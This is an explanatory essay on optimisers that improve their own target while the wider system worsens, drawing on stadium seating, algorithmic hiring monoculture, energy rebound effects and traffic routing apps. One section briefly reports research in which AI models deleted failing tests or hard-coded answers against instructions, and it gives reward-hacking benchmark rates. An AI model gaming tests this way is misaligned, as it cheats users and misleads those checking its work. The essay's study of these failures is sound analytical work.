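# Judging an Optimiser That Meets Its Own Target While the Wider System Gets Worse

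## What it means to meet a target while the system gets worse

A person, a company or a machine can leave the people around it worse off by succeeding at its own task. The usual classroom example is spectators at a stadium. An economics text from Flat World Knowledge (2019) describes how some fans stand up to see better, the people behind them then have to stand too, and eventually the whole stadium is standing. Nobody sees any better than when everyone was sitting, and everyone has a tired back. The fans would probably vote to sit down, but nobody holds a vote, and a fan who sits down alone can't see.

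The same pattern also occurs outside stadiums. The Harvard Crimson (1977) used a version in which a circus crowd stands on tiptoe to explain the economist Fred Hirsch's argument about status, in which the latest dress from Paris is worth very little once everyone else has one.

### The terms

An *optimiser* is any system, AI or not, that chooses actions to raise or lower a stated measure, such as a routing app or a fan deciding whether to stand. The *local target* is the measure that the optimiser's makers or users want it to improve, which for the fan is their own enjoyment of the game. The *system outcome* is a measure over everyone and everything affected, which here is the enjoyment of the whole stadium. The *adoption rate* is the share of participants who use the optimiser, which here is the share of fans standing.

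An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the party making the choice. Pollution is the traditional example. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) explains that a polluter weighs its own costs and profits but not the costs to its neighbours, so the private cost of production is lower than the total cost to society.

An *equilibrium*, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, is a state in which no participant gains by changing only its own action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates it with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects both confess and get five years each, although they would have got two years each if both had stayed silent. The word means that the state is stable, which does not mean the state is good. In *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*, Schelling (1978) gives the example of a hanged man, whose body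 is in equilibrium once it stops swinging, though "nobody is going to insist that the man is all right."

Some invented numbers help here. Suppose that a fan's afternoon, counting both the view and the sore back, is worth the following points:

| | This fan sits | This fan stands |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else sits | 6 | 8 |
| Everyone else stands | 2 | 4 |

Standing is worth two points more in either row, so everyone stands and ends up with 4 instead of 6. If the losses grow evenly with the number standing, each fan who gets up gains 2 points and lowers the rest of the crowd's total by about 4. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, his earlier study of either-or choices, Schelling (1973) defined the prisoner's dilemma in the same terms, as a choice that affects the chooser and the other person in opposite directions, with the larger effect on the other person.

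Schelling also plotted the value of each choice against the number of people making it. When a tenth of the stadium stands, each standing fan scores 7.6, up from 6 when everyone was seated. When half the stadium stands, the standing fans are back to 6. Past that point they are worse off than before anyone stood, but still better off than if they sat down. A comparison of standing and seated fans would show a two-point advantage for standing at every adoption rate (the direct effect), yet each fan loses two points when the stadium goes from nobody standing to everybody standing (the total effect). One fan can't fix this by sitting down, because sitting beats the all-standing result only if more than half the stadium sits down together.

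### The three conditions

A *divergence* is the case in which the local target improves, the system outcome worsens, and the improvement causes the worsening.

An optimiser improves an outcome if the outcome is better than the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened without the optimiser or with a stated alternative in its place. A fan in a standing crowd has 4 points, fewer than at the start of the game, but standing has still improved that fan's result because sitting in the same crowd would yield 2. For the local target, the comparison changes one user's choice and holds everyone else's fixed, while for the system outcome it is between the whole system with the optimiser and the whole system without it. Most confusion about whether a tool "works" comes from using evidence from one comparison to answer a question about the other.

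All three conditions are necessary. If a factory's scheduling program raises the factory's own fuel bill and also puts more smoke over the town, both the factory and the town are worse off. The program has simply malfunctioned, and ordinary testing should catch it.

A company that uses software to speed up its research may profit while also making discoveries that others can build on. Helbling gives research as the standard example of a positive externality, an effect that benefits outsiders. Even a harmful externality doesn't always make the whole system worse. If each standing fan gained 2 points and reduced the others' combined total by only 1, the stadium's total would rise, although some people would still have cause to complain.

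The causal link is the easiest condition to assume without checking. A delivery firm may install a route planner that cuts its fuel costs in the same month that a port closure delays parcels across the country. The local measure improves and the system measure worsens, but the port closure caused the delays.

All three conditions hold at once in a model of hiring from Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. Two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest remaining name on its ranking. A firm can use its own human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of those made by the other firm's evaluator, or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for any level of human accuracy, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm does better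 to use whatever its rival does, even though both firms would hire better people on average if neither used it.

The result rests on two assumptions. One is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list is better, on average, than the second candidate on that list. The other is that a firm choosing second does better when the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking, because a strong candidate is more likely to be still available.

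The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the human evaluators. A firm whose rival uses that algorithm prefers its own human evaluator, who gives an independent opinion. The algorithm's accuracy is then raised until the firm is indifferent. At that point, when both firms use the algorithm, each does exactly as well as it would by switching to a human evaluator while its rival kept the algorithm. But a firm with a human evaluator does better if its rival also uses one, because that rival leaves better candidates behind. Both firms would therefore gain if both went back to human evaluators. If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm strictly prefers it, but both would still be better off if both used human evaluators.

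The harm occurs only within a range of accuracy. A near-perfect algorithm would steer the two firms to the two best candidates, and nothing would be lost. The harm is also bounded. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) extended the model to any number of firms and ranking sources. They proved that the total value of the people hired in equilibrium is at least half of the best achievable total if, roughly, each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If sources can violate that condition without limit, there is no such bound. They describe the result as reassuring, and as a worst case it is, but losing half the value of one's hires would still be serious, and the theorem does not estimate the loss in any actual labour market.

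### Three failures that look similar

Reward hacking is the failure that AI developers are most likely to think of first. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines it as improving a measured objective by exploiting omissions or artifacts in the measure, without improving the intended outcome. *Breaking Bad* (2026) describes a clear case in which researchers gave AI models coding tasks that conflicting tests had made impossible. The models often deleted the failing test or hard-coded the function, despite explicit instructions not to. A user who receives that code has been cheated, whereas in a divergence the user receives code that works.

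The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured exploit rates ranging from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A rate of zero is good evidence that a model does its tasks honestly under those test conditions, but it is not evidence about what happens when a million people give the same honest model the same task.

Goodhart's law is that a proxy, a measure used in place of something harder to measure, stops tracking the real goal when it is optimised hard enough. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which stronger optimisation of a learned reward first raised true performance and then lowered it. When a recommender maximises clicks, a reader who wants informative articles loses out.

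It is useful to keep Goodhart's law for failures within one user's goal. A driver who installs a routing app to get home sooner, and does, never meant that target as a proxy for the good of society, so the law doesn't describe the divergence well. Applying the law on a larger scale is fair when a city promotes the app to reduce traffic and judges it by its users' travel times, because the city is using those times as a proxy. The practical check is to ask the users whether they would be unhappy to learn exactly what the optimiser did for them. If they would, the problem is probably reward hacking or a bad proxy.

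Deliberate harm is easier to separate in principle, because somebody intends it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sorts risks by who, if anyone, intends harm. In misuse, a user instructs the system to cause harm, whereas structural risks arise from interactions in which no single agent is at fault. A pure divergence is a structural risk. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment, noting that each structural risk often needs its own approach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly distinguishes misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and warns that real cases can fall into several categories. For example, a pricing program may push up prices across a market without anyone intending it, or because its owner hoped it would.

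In the pure case, the user asked for something legitimate and got it. An evaluator who looks only at the bad result can easily miss this and look for a defect in the optimiser. Großmann argues that we cannot conclude from a harmful outcome alone that an AI system was misaligned, since people can call almost any bad consequence unintended afterwards. He proposes judging the system against a target fixed in advance.

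### Why testing one optimiser is not enough

A local success can make the wider system worse in three ways. First, the optimiser may make something cheaper or easier to use, and people then use so much more of it that the saving disappears, as can happen with energy. Second, advice that is good for one person, such as taking a quiet side road, can become bad when many people follow it. Third, competitors may respond to the optimiser in ways that leave the market worse off, as when pricing algorithms push one another's prices up.

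The usual test places one optimiser in an environment that does not react to it, such as a simulator with scripted traffic or a file of past sales. This holds total demand, the number of other users and the behaviour of rivals constant, but each of the three routes works by changing one of those. In the stadium, the equivalent test is to have one fan stand while the others stay seated, and that fan gains two points. Repeating it with ten thousand fans, one at a time, gives the same result, so a larger sample does not help. The test is still useful for showing that the local target improves, but it does not measure the effect on the wider system.

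*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) describes a landscape that shifts with every move a system makes, because other optimisers respond to it. Even when there is only one optimiser, recorded data cannot show how its actions will change what happens next. For example, old crime reports cannot capture the feedback loop in predictive policing that Großmann cites from Ensign and colleagues, in which a model sends more police to an area, the police observe more crime there, and the new observations lead the model to send still more.

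Simulations show that competent AI agents with ordinary goals can make a shared system worse without anyone designing them to. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents competed for a limited pool of computing power, each trying to do its own task as well as possible. They kept asking for too much, although they received a report on the state of the whole system every round. Instructions that put the system's rules ahead of task quality improved efficiency but did not stop the overuse. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes the same mechanism with a shared energy reserve, where several agents each withdraw energy to meet a present need and together reduce later service for the group. Both simulations are small and artificial, so the size of the effect in them is weak evidence about any real system.

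*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers cannot reliably infer collective behaviour from individual agents. Yet most AI safety research still examines models one at a time, according to *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

An evaluator therefore has to identify the route first, by asking whether people would do more of the activity, converge on the same resource, or provoke a reaction from competitors if nearly everyone used the optimiser. More than one of these may apply. The route indicates where the harm would appear, and so which outcomes to measure. The evaluator should choose those outcomes, preferably before any results are in, and then compare the system with its counterfactual at the adoption rate the optimiser has reached or will soon reach. The last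 step is to weigh any measured loss against the users' gains, taking into account who bears the loss and what would realistically have been used instead of the optimiser.

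## Rebound: efficiency gains that raise total use

The idea that cheaper use can cancel a saving, or more than cancel it, goes back to the economist William Stanley Jevons, who applied it to coal in *The Coal Question* (1865). Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal they burned per ton of iron, the local target, to less than a third of its former amount, yet their total coal consumption rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863. Jevons worried about total consumption because he expected Britain's cheap coal to run out.

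Those figures imply that iron output grew more than thirtyfold, but they do not show how much of that growth came from the better furnaces. Railway companies were laying track all over Britain in those decades and would have bought a great deal of iron even if furnaces had stayed inefficient.

### Direct, indirect and economy-wide rebound

*Rebound* is the share of an expected saving that disappears because cheaper use leads to more use. Rebound above 100% is called backfire, or Jevons' paradox.

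*Direct rebound* is extra use of the improved product, as when the owner of an efficient car drives more. *Indirect rebound* comes from spending the money saved on other things. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) gives the example of a driver who spends the fuel savings on a flight, which uses a lot of energy, or on books and films, which use much less.

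*Economy-wide rebound* also includes effects that spread through markets. If efficient cars reduce demand for petrol, the oil price falls and other drivers burn more petrol. Cheaper energy services can also help energy-intensive industries grow, and inventions can spread to other products, as when methods for making lighter aircraft lead to lighter cars. A comparison between owners of efficient cars and other drivers misses these effects, and it slightly overstates the savings from efficient cars because cheaper oil raises the other drivers' consumption.

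The fall in the oil price cannot cause backfire by itself, because the price stays down only if total demand stays down. Gillingham and colleagues suspect that this effect cancels 20 to 30% of an expected oil saving, but it could cancel about 76% if oil producers responded very little to the price and drivers responded a lot. Claims of backfire therefore depend mainly on economic growth, the part of rebound with the least evidence.

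### The arithmetic

The formula is:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

Suppose an air conditioner uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year and a more efficient model should use 90. If the owner runs the new one a little more and it uses 91, the saving is 9 kilowatt-hours instead of the expected 10, so rebound is 10%. If the new one uses 105, the saving is −5 and rebound is 150%.

A simple rule predicts the result from two numbers. The first is *k*, the factor by which efficiency improves. The second is *e*, the price elasticity of demand for the service, which is roughly the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. Assume that energy is the whole cost of the service and that *e* stays the same at every price. The steps are then short:

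1. Each unit of the service needs 1/*k* as much energy, so its price is also divided by *k*.
2. At the lower price, people use *k*^*e* times as much of the service.
3. Total energy use is the amount of service multiplied by the energy per unit, so it changes by a factor of *k*^*e* ÷ *k*, or *k*^(*e*−1).

A 25% gain in efficiency (*k* = 1.25) would cut energy use by 20% if nobody changed their behaviour. The table shows what happens to energy use when people do change their behaviour.

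| Elasticity (*e*) | Use of the service | Energy use | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | up 6.9% | down 14.5% | about 28% |
| 1 | up 25% | no change | 100% |
| 1.5 | up 39.8% | up 11.8% | about 159% |

Backfire therefore occurs only when the elasticity is above one. For small improvements, the rebound percentage almost equals the elasticity, so economists often estimate rebound from how people respond to fuel prices.

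Energy is seldom the whole cost of a service, which makes backfire less likely. If energy is half the cost, the same gain in efficiency cuts the price by 10% instead of 20%. With an elasticity of 1.5, energy use then falls by about 6%, whereas the simple rule predicted a rise of almost 12%.

Measured elasticities are mostly low. Gillingham and colleagues reviewed the studies they considered most reliable on driving, petrol and household electricity in rich countries, and concluded that direct rebound is usually between 5 and 25%, with some estimates up to about 40%. These figures cover the short and medium run. The long-run response is probably larger, because people can move house or change jobs, but it is much harder to measure. People may also respond differently to efficiency than to prices, since a driver sees the price of petrol at every fill-up but may rarely think about the engine's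 efficiency.

### Mexico's refrigerators and air conditioners

From 2009, the Mexican government paid households to replace refrigerators and air conditioners at least ten years old with efficient new ones, and recyclers destroyed the old machines. *Cash for Coolers* (Davis, Fuchs and Gertler, 2012) measured the result using electricity bills from more than 26 million households, nearly every residential customer in the country.

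They matched each participant with the nearest household that had not taken part, often next door, and compared how the two households' consumption changed. They also compared each household with itself in the same calendar month, so that a hot August would not be mistaken for an effect of the programme. As a check, they assigned the neighbours imaginary replacement dates and found no corresponding change in their bills.

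A new refrigerator cut a participating household's electricity use by 11 kilowatt-hours a month, or about 7%. A new air conditioner increased use by an average of about 6 kilowatt-hours a month, almost all of it in summer. The World Bank had predicted that each refrigerator would save 481 kilowatt-hours a year and each air conditioner 1,200. Instead, each refrigerator saved 132 kilowatt-hours a year and each air conditioner added about 80.

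Those numbers give a rebound of 73% for refrigerators and 107% for air conditioners, but neither figure is a good estimate because the formula treats any shortfall in savings as extra use, whatever the cause. Most people leave a refrigerator plugged in all day whatever it costs to run, so there is little room for extra use. Davis and colleagues point to other causes: some new refrigerators were larger or had ice dispensers, and some old ones were probably barely working when their owners handed them in.

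Rebound is more plausible with air conditioners, because a family that used to cool the house only on the worst days can now afford to do it more often. But extra use is probably not the whole explanation. Engineering data suggested that a new unit, run for the same number of hours, would save about 100 kilowatt-hours a year, far below the World Bank's figure. For electricity use to rise by 80 kilowatt-hours instead, households would have had to run their units 26% longer, which implies an elasticity of about 2, compared with 0.27 in an earlier American study. Davis and colleagues do not rule out the higher number for poorer households, but they think the increase had several causes.

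A rebound percentage depends on the expected saving as much as on the measured one. The same air conditioners show a rebound of 180% instead of 107% when the engineering estimate is used as the expected saving, although nothing about the households has changed. Anyone who quotes a rebound percentage should therefore say where the expected saving came from.

We have less need to separate the causes when judging the programme itself. Gillingham and colleagues distinguish a costless improvement in efficiency alone from a policy that also changes a product's price, size and quality. Mexico's programme was the second kind, and the government needed to know its effect on the electricity bill. The final version of the study, *Cash for Coolers* (2014), covered 1.9 million participating households. It estimated that the programme cost more than $500 for each ton of carbon dioxide avoided, which is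 an expensive way to cut emissions whatever share of the shortfall is rebound.

### Estimates for whole economies

When an efficiency gain changes the oil price for everyone, researchers have no unaffected group to use as a comparison. To estimate the economy-wide rebound, they have to model what would have happened without the gain.

*Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviews 33 studies that estimated economy-wide rebound. Twenty-one used computable general equilibrium models, which are large sets of equations for the producers, consumers and markets in an economy. Modellers compare runs of the equations with and without the efficiency gain. The average rebound was 58% in these studies and 71% in the other twelve, which used different methods. Brockway and colleagues conclude that rebound may cancel more than half of the energy savings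 expected from efficiency gains.

Results varied very widely around the averages, from about 12% or less to more than 200%, when the modellers changed their assumptions. Rebound depends largely on how easily firms can use energy in place of labour or equipment. If they can do so easily, they use much more energy when energy services become cheaper; otherwise, rebound is small. Economists have studied this question for decades without agreeing on the numbers.

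Measured rebound also depends on where the modeller draws the boundary. In one pair of studies, rebound in electricity was about 27% for the United Kingdom but 131% for Scotland, largely because Scotland exports so much electricity to England and Wales. A study of German industry found less rebound worldwide than within Germany, because more efficient German factories took business from factories elsewhere. The choice of measure can even reverse the conclusion. In one model of household efficiency, energy use fell, with a rebound of about 40%, but carbon emissions rose because the country's electricity was already low in carbon.

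The 71% figure deserves less weight than the 58%. One of the twelve studies behind it averages 150% across national estimates that range from −2,716% for Brazil to 636% for Indonesia. Brockway and colleagues themselves call that range implausible. They put more trust in a model of the world economy that started from actual efficiency policies and gave an estimate of about 50%.

Bruns, Moneta and Stern (2019), in *Estimating the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect Using Empirically Identified Structural Vector Autoregressions*, tried to estimate the rebound without most of the economic assumptions. They used a statistical method to isolate sudden falls in American energy use that neither energy prices nor national income explained. They treated these falls as efficiency gains and tracked energy use afterwards. Using one version of the method on monthly data from 1992 to 2016, they estimated that 78%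 of the saving had disappeared after one year and 94% after two. The estimate after four years was 100%, with a 90% confidence interval of 91 to 110%. Other versions gave similar results, although quarterly data going back to 1973 produced wider intervals.

If that is right, costless efficiency gains save energy for only a few years. The weak point is that the method may mistake other shocks for efficiency gains. A mild winter also lowers energy use for reasons unrelated to prices or income, and when normal weather returns, the method could record an efficiency gain followed by a complete rebound. Bruns and colleagues note that their estimate depends on having included the other important influences on energy use. Adding industrial output and the mix of fuels changed the result little, which helps, but neither would account for the weather.

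Gillingham and colleagues are sceptical of estimates of total rebound. A modeller who assumes that energy and other inputs must be used in fixed proportions will find no rebound, while one who assumes they are perfect substitutes can find backfire, so the result depends partly on the assumption. Historical data make the effect of efficiency hard to isolate, because energy use, efficiency and incomes have all risen together for a century. Their guess, which they call subjective, is that total rebound from a costless improvement will not exceed 60% in most cases.

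That is surprisingly close to the 58% average from the models. The two reviews differ considerably in tone, but both fit a starting assumption that around half of the expected saving survives. Backfire is possible in particular industries and countries, but anyone who claims it needs evidence for that case.

### Energy use by AI

Jevons's comparison between energy per unit of output and total energy use also applies to AI. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, 33 times less than a year earlier. The company's data centres nevertheless used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023. The International Energy Agency estimated that all the world's data centres together used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, around 1.5% of global electricity use, and projected that their total would more than double by 2030.

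Google's two figures together do not establish a rebound of well over 100%. The fall in energy use is for one kind of request, but the same data centres also run search, video and other companies' software, and they train new models as well as answering requests.

Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, apply the categories of rebound research to AI. For direct rebound, they observe that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million graphics processors in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even though the hardware was becoming more efficient. Indirect rebound includes people replacing their phones early to get AI features. They also describe effects on how people spend their time. For example, a robot that sweeps the floor frees time that its owner might spend reading or driving to the shops.

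The paper is useful as a list of places to look for rebound. It is weaker as evidence of rebound, because most of its examples show only that efficiency and total use rose together, as they did in Scottish ironmaking. Companies might have bought most of those processors anyway, because the models had improved and more people had heard of them.

The price rule is also hard to apply here. Many people pay nothing per request, so a fall in the energy cost of a request gives them no direct reason to send more. The increase has to come from the company, which may raise its usage limits, add AI answers to products whose users didn't ask for them, or spend the saving on a larger model that writes longer answers. Energy is also only one of the company's costs, along with chips, buildings and staff. An evaluator would therefore need to know what the company did with the saving, as well as how customers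 respond to prices.

#### The cooling controller

In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that a machine-learning system had cut the energy used for cooling at a Google data centre by up to 40%. After accounting for other losses, this reduced the centre's overhead, the energy used for everything except computing, by 15%. The optimiser met its target, but Google's total energy use kept growing. Its data centres consumed 14.4 terawatt-hours in 2020 and 30.8 in 2024, and Luccioni and colleagues note that the company's greenhouse gas emissions rose by 48% from 2019, mainly because of its data centres.

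The improvement in the local target is very unlikely to have caused the worse system outcome, although the combination looks like divergence. Suppose a data centre uses 100 units of electricity for computing and 12 for overhead. Cutting the overhead by 15% saves 1.8 of the 112 units, making the centre about 1.6% more efficient. Even if electricity were the only cost, the elasticity of demand for computing would have to be about 44 for that gain to double total energy use, far above any estimate in this literature.

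Google's electricity use would almost certainly have grown about as much with the old cooling system, and the total would probably have been slightly higher. The controller worked as intended, and the growth had other causes. One of them must be cheaper computing, because chip efficiency has improved by far more than 1.6% and few companies could have afforded to run today's AI models on the chips of 2010. Its share of the growth is difficult to estimate from two rising lines on a chart.

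#### The long-run effect

AI also both raises and lowers energy use outside data centres. Luccioni and colleagues report Google's finding that its AI navigation reduced emissions by an average of 3.4%, but they also warn that AI makes oil and gas extraction more productive. In *A short framing article about energy use and AI, just released*, Koomey (2026) writes that he and Eric Masanet, another energy researcher, concluded that nobody can know in advance whether AI will raise or lower net energy use over the long term. For instance, AI might help to sell more goods through targeted advertising, or help batteries to bring more renewable power onto the grid.

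That is a reasonable position, and it should trouble optimists and pessimists equally, but some smaller questions can still be answered. Koomey and Masanet recommend using consistent test cases and measuring energy use, costs and pollution before and after a new AI system comes into use. A factory that installs an AI scheduler can measure its own electricity use and output, even if nobody can yet calculate how AI will affect the world's energy use by 2050.

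### When extra use is a gain

For a family in Mexico that can finally cool the bedroom at night, the extra use is the main benefit of the new air conditioner, though so far it has been counted only as a loss, subtracted from the expected saving.

The main argument of Gillingham and colleagues is that people who use more of a cheaper service do so because they value it, since they could have kept their old habits and saved the money. Rebound therefore makes society worse off only if the harm to other people outweighs those private gains. Gillingham and colleagues think policymakers are usually wrong to try to suppress rebound, because the purpose of policy is to make people better off rather than to minimise energy use.

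This is a strong argument against treating every kilowatt-hour of savings lost to rebound as waste. Rebound below 100% also leaves total energy use lower than it would have been. Users get more of the service, and if energy use is the system outcome, it improves along with the optimiser's target, though by less than forecast.

When the price of electricity leaves out the harm from pollution, the extra use can make society worse off. Suppose an hour of cooling is worth 12 cents to a household. The electricity for that hour cost 13 cents with the old machine, so the household left it off. It costs 10 cents with the new one, so the household switches it on and gains 2 cents. If the power station's smoke does 1 cent of damage to other people, society still gains 1 cent. If the damage is 5 cents, society loses 3 cents, even though the household made a sensible decision.

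By the same reasoning, the last hours of use are the ones that do net harm. People keep adding hours until the last one is worth barely more than it costs them, so even a small amount of damage they don't pay for makes that hour a net loss. Earlier hours may be worth far more than the damage they do. An evaluator has to weigh the harm from the extra use against both the users' gains and the pollution avoided during the hours they would have used the machine anyway. With backfire, total pollution normally rises, and the case for the machine then depends entirely on how much people value the extra service.

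Higher energy prices can remove much of the rebound. Brockway and Sorrell (2021) list carbon taxes and higher efficiency targets among the possible responses. Under the simple rule, if efficiency improves by 25% and a tax raises the energy price by 25%, the service costs the same as before, so people have no reason to use more of it and the full 20% saving remains. A binding cap on emissions instead fixes the total in advance, so a more efficient machine makes the limit cheaper to meet, and any rebound in emissions has to come from places or fuels that the cap does not cover.

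A tax equal to the damage also burdens users less than a rule against using more. A 5-cent tax would raise the cost of the household's extra hour from 10 cents to 15. The family would leave the air conditioner off when cooling was worth only 12 cents to them, but would still run it on a very hot night, when cooling was worth 20.

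## Routing apps that save one driver time and cost others more

Congestion is another harmful externality. A driver who joins a busy road slows everyone else a little, and an app that looks for its user's fastest route doesn't account for that delay. Unlike rebound, this harm can occur without any extra travel. The same people can make the same trips at the same hour and all arrive later because of the roads they chose.

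### Pigou's two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou described the simplest case in 1920. Suppose 1,000 drivers want to go from one town to another, by either a wide road or a narrow one. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes *x* hours when a share *x* of the drivers use it, so it takes half an hour if half of them do and an hour if they all do.

As long as anyone is on the wide road, the narrow road takes less than an hour and that person would save time by switching. So everyone ends up on the narrow road, and the trip takes an hour. Traffic researchers call this a *Wardrop equilibrium*, after John Wardrop, who defined it in 1952. All routes in use take the same time, and no unused route would be faster. It is a Nash equilibrium with so many drivers that one car makes no noticeable difference.

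The *system optimum* is the pattern of traffic with the lowest total travel time. With a share *x* on the narrow road, the average trip in hours is

*x* · *x* + (1 − *x*) · 1 = 1 − *x* + *x*²

which is lowest when *x* is one half. Half the drivers then take half an hour and the other half take an hour, for an average of 0.75 hours. The equilibrium average is 4/3 of that. This ratio is the *price of anarchy*, the total cost when each participant chooses for itself divided by the lowest total cost achievable.

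Each driver sees only part of the effect of taking the narrow road. Every extra car adds 3.6 seconds to the trip of everyone on that road. If 799 drivers are already there and one more switches from the wide road, that driver's trip falls from 60 minutes to 48, a saving of 12. The other 799 drivers lose 3.6 seconds each, or about 48 minutes in total.

#### The toll that closes the gap

A toll can make drivers take that cost into account. Let *t*(*x*) be the time on the narrow road and *t*′(*x*) the rate at which it rises as more drivers use it. The average trip is *x* · *t*(*x*) + (1 − *x*), and setting its slope to zero gives the condition for the optimum:

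*t*(*x*) + *x* · *t*′(*x*) = 1

Without a toll, drivers keep switching until *t*(*x*) = 1. The missing term, *x* · *t*′(*x*), is the delay that one more driver causes to all the others, so a toll worth that much time makes each driver's choice match the optimum. In Pigou's example, *t*′(*x*) is 1 and the best *x* is one half, so the toll should be worth half an hour. A driver on the narrow road then spends half an hour driving and pays a toll worth another half hour. Together these equal the hour it takes to drive the wide road, so nobody gains by switching.

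The toll by itself doesn't make drivers better off, because each still gives up an hour in time or money. The whole gain is the toll revenue, which is worth a quarter of an hour per driver. Drivers benefit only if the authority returns the money or spends it on something useful.

In *A Route Choice Experiment with an Efficient Toll*, Hartman (2009) tested this in a laboratory with groups of 18 people, who lost money for every minute of travel. A highway always took 20 minutes, and a bridge took 9 minutes plus one for each person on it. In theory 11 people would use the bridge, and on average 10.9 did. The average trip took 20.20 minutes, slightly longer than the 20 minutes it would have taken without the bridge. With a toll worth six minutes of travel, the average trip fell to 18.51 minutes, close to the lowest possible average of 18.32.

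Individual rounds were messier than the averages. One group reached the equilibrium in its third round, but then eight people switched roads at once and 15 ended up on the bridge. The Wardrop equilibrium seems to describe a typical morning better than any particular one. The experiment also gave everyone the same cost per minute, whereas real drivers differ widely in how much they value their time.

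#### How bad can it get?

In Pigou's example, selfish driving adds a third to the average trip time. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that it never adds more than a third on any network where the delay on every road is linear, meaning that a road takes some fixed time plus a constant amount for each car.

On real roads, by contrast, traffic flows freely until a road is nearly full, and then each extra car causes much more delay. If the narrow road takes *x*⁴ hours instead of *x*, everyone still ends up on it and the trip still takes an hour, but the best arrangement would put about 67% of drivers there and cut the average to 28 minutes. The ratio between those two times is about 2.15, and it grows without limit as the curve gets steeper.

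A high price of anarchy is not evidence against an app, though, because it compares selfish driving with an ideal that few cities have ever achieved. An app should be compared with how people would drive without it, and they were already choosing routes selfishly long before smartphones.

### Braess's paradox

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can slow everyone down. *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2012) gives a version with 4,000 drivers going from A to B. The northern route starts on a narrow road, which takes *x*/100 minutes when *x* cars use it, and finishes on a wide road that always takes 45 minutes. The southern route has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

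Engineers now open a link between the midpoints of the two routes, so short that crossing it takes no time. A driver can avoid both wide roads by taking the northern narrow road, crossing the link, and finishing on the southern narrow road. The first driver to try this gets to B in about 40 minutes.

The others soon follow. Even with all 4,000 cars on it, a narrow road takes only 40 minutes, so it is always faster than a wide road that takes 45. Everyone ends up using both narrow roads, and the trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to one of the old routes would need 85 minutes.

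If exactly 500 drivers crossed the link and the rest stayed on the old routes, the average trip would fall slightly, from 65 minutes to 64.7. Trips get longer because too many drivers use the link, and no individual driver has a reason to stop using it.

### How an app can act like a new road

An app that tells drivers about a road they didn't know can have the same effect as building it. In Pigou's example, suppose that only half the drivers know about the narrow road. The average trip then takes 45 minutes, which is the lowest possible average. If an app tells everyone else, the average rises to 60 minutes. The new users' trips still take an hour, and the drivers who already knew the road lose half an hour.

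The app's own users can also end up worse off on Braess's network. *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic* (Cabannes, 2022) repeats a 2019 example by Cabannes and his colleagues, in which drivers without the app don't know about the link. As more drivers adopt the app, trips get longer for both groups. The table shows the same process with the 4,000 drivers above, assuming those without the app split evenly between the two old routes.

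| Adoption rate | App users (minutes) | Other drivers (minutes) | Average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 65 | 65 |
| 12.5% | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 25% | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 50% | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 75% | 70 | 80 | 72.5 |
| 100% | 80 | – | 80 |

App users are faster than other drivers at every adoption rate, just as the standing fans always did better than the seated ones. Once more than a quarter of drivers use the app, the average trip takes longer than it did without the app. Above 62.5% adoption, even app users are slower than they were before anyone had it.

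Cabannes also gives an example with the opposite result. The roads are the same, but drivers without the app know only the route over the link, and the app tells its users about the other two. Trips get shorter for everyone as adoption rises. At full adoption, traffic is the same in both examples, but trips are about 7% longer than before in the first and about 12% shorter in the second, because drivers started out knowing different routes.

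In *Informational Braess' Paradox*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) worked out which road networks can make a group of drivers slower after they learn about more roads. This can't happen if the network consists of sections laid end to end and, within each section, every route has at least one stretch of road that no other route uses. On any other network, it will happen for some set of delays.

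A wider class of networks is safe if only one group lacks full information and the app tells that group about every road. These are the networks in which no two routes use the same road in opposite directions. Braess's network is not one of them, because drivers could cross the link either way.

Few real road networks meet the stricter condition, and Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the paradox is hard to rule out in practice. They are right, but the theorem proves only that some delays would produce the paradox. Those delays might be rare or bizarre, so we need data or simulation to tell whether apps slow a given city down.

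### Traffic on local streets

The clearest evidence of harm comes from streets near congested motorways. Cabannes studied five routes through part of Los Angeles, one along Interstate 210 and four mainly on city streets. On one afternoon in March 2014, the motorway was the fastest route until about 4 pm. Congestion then slowed it so much that all five routes took roughly the same time for the next hour, as they should in a Wardrop equilibrium, where no driver can save time by switching routes.

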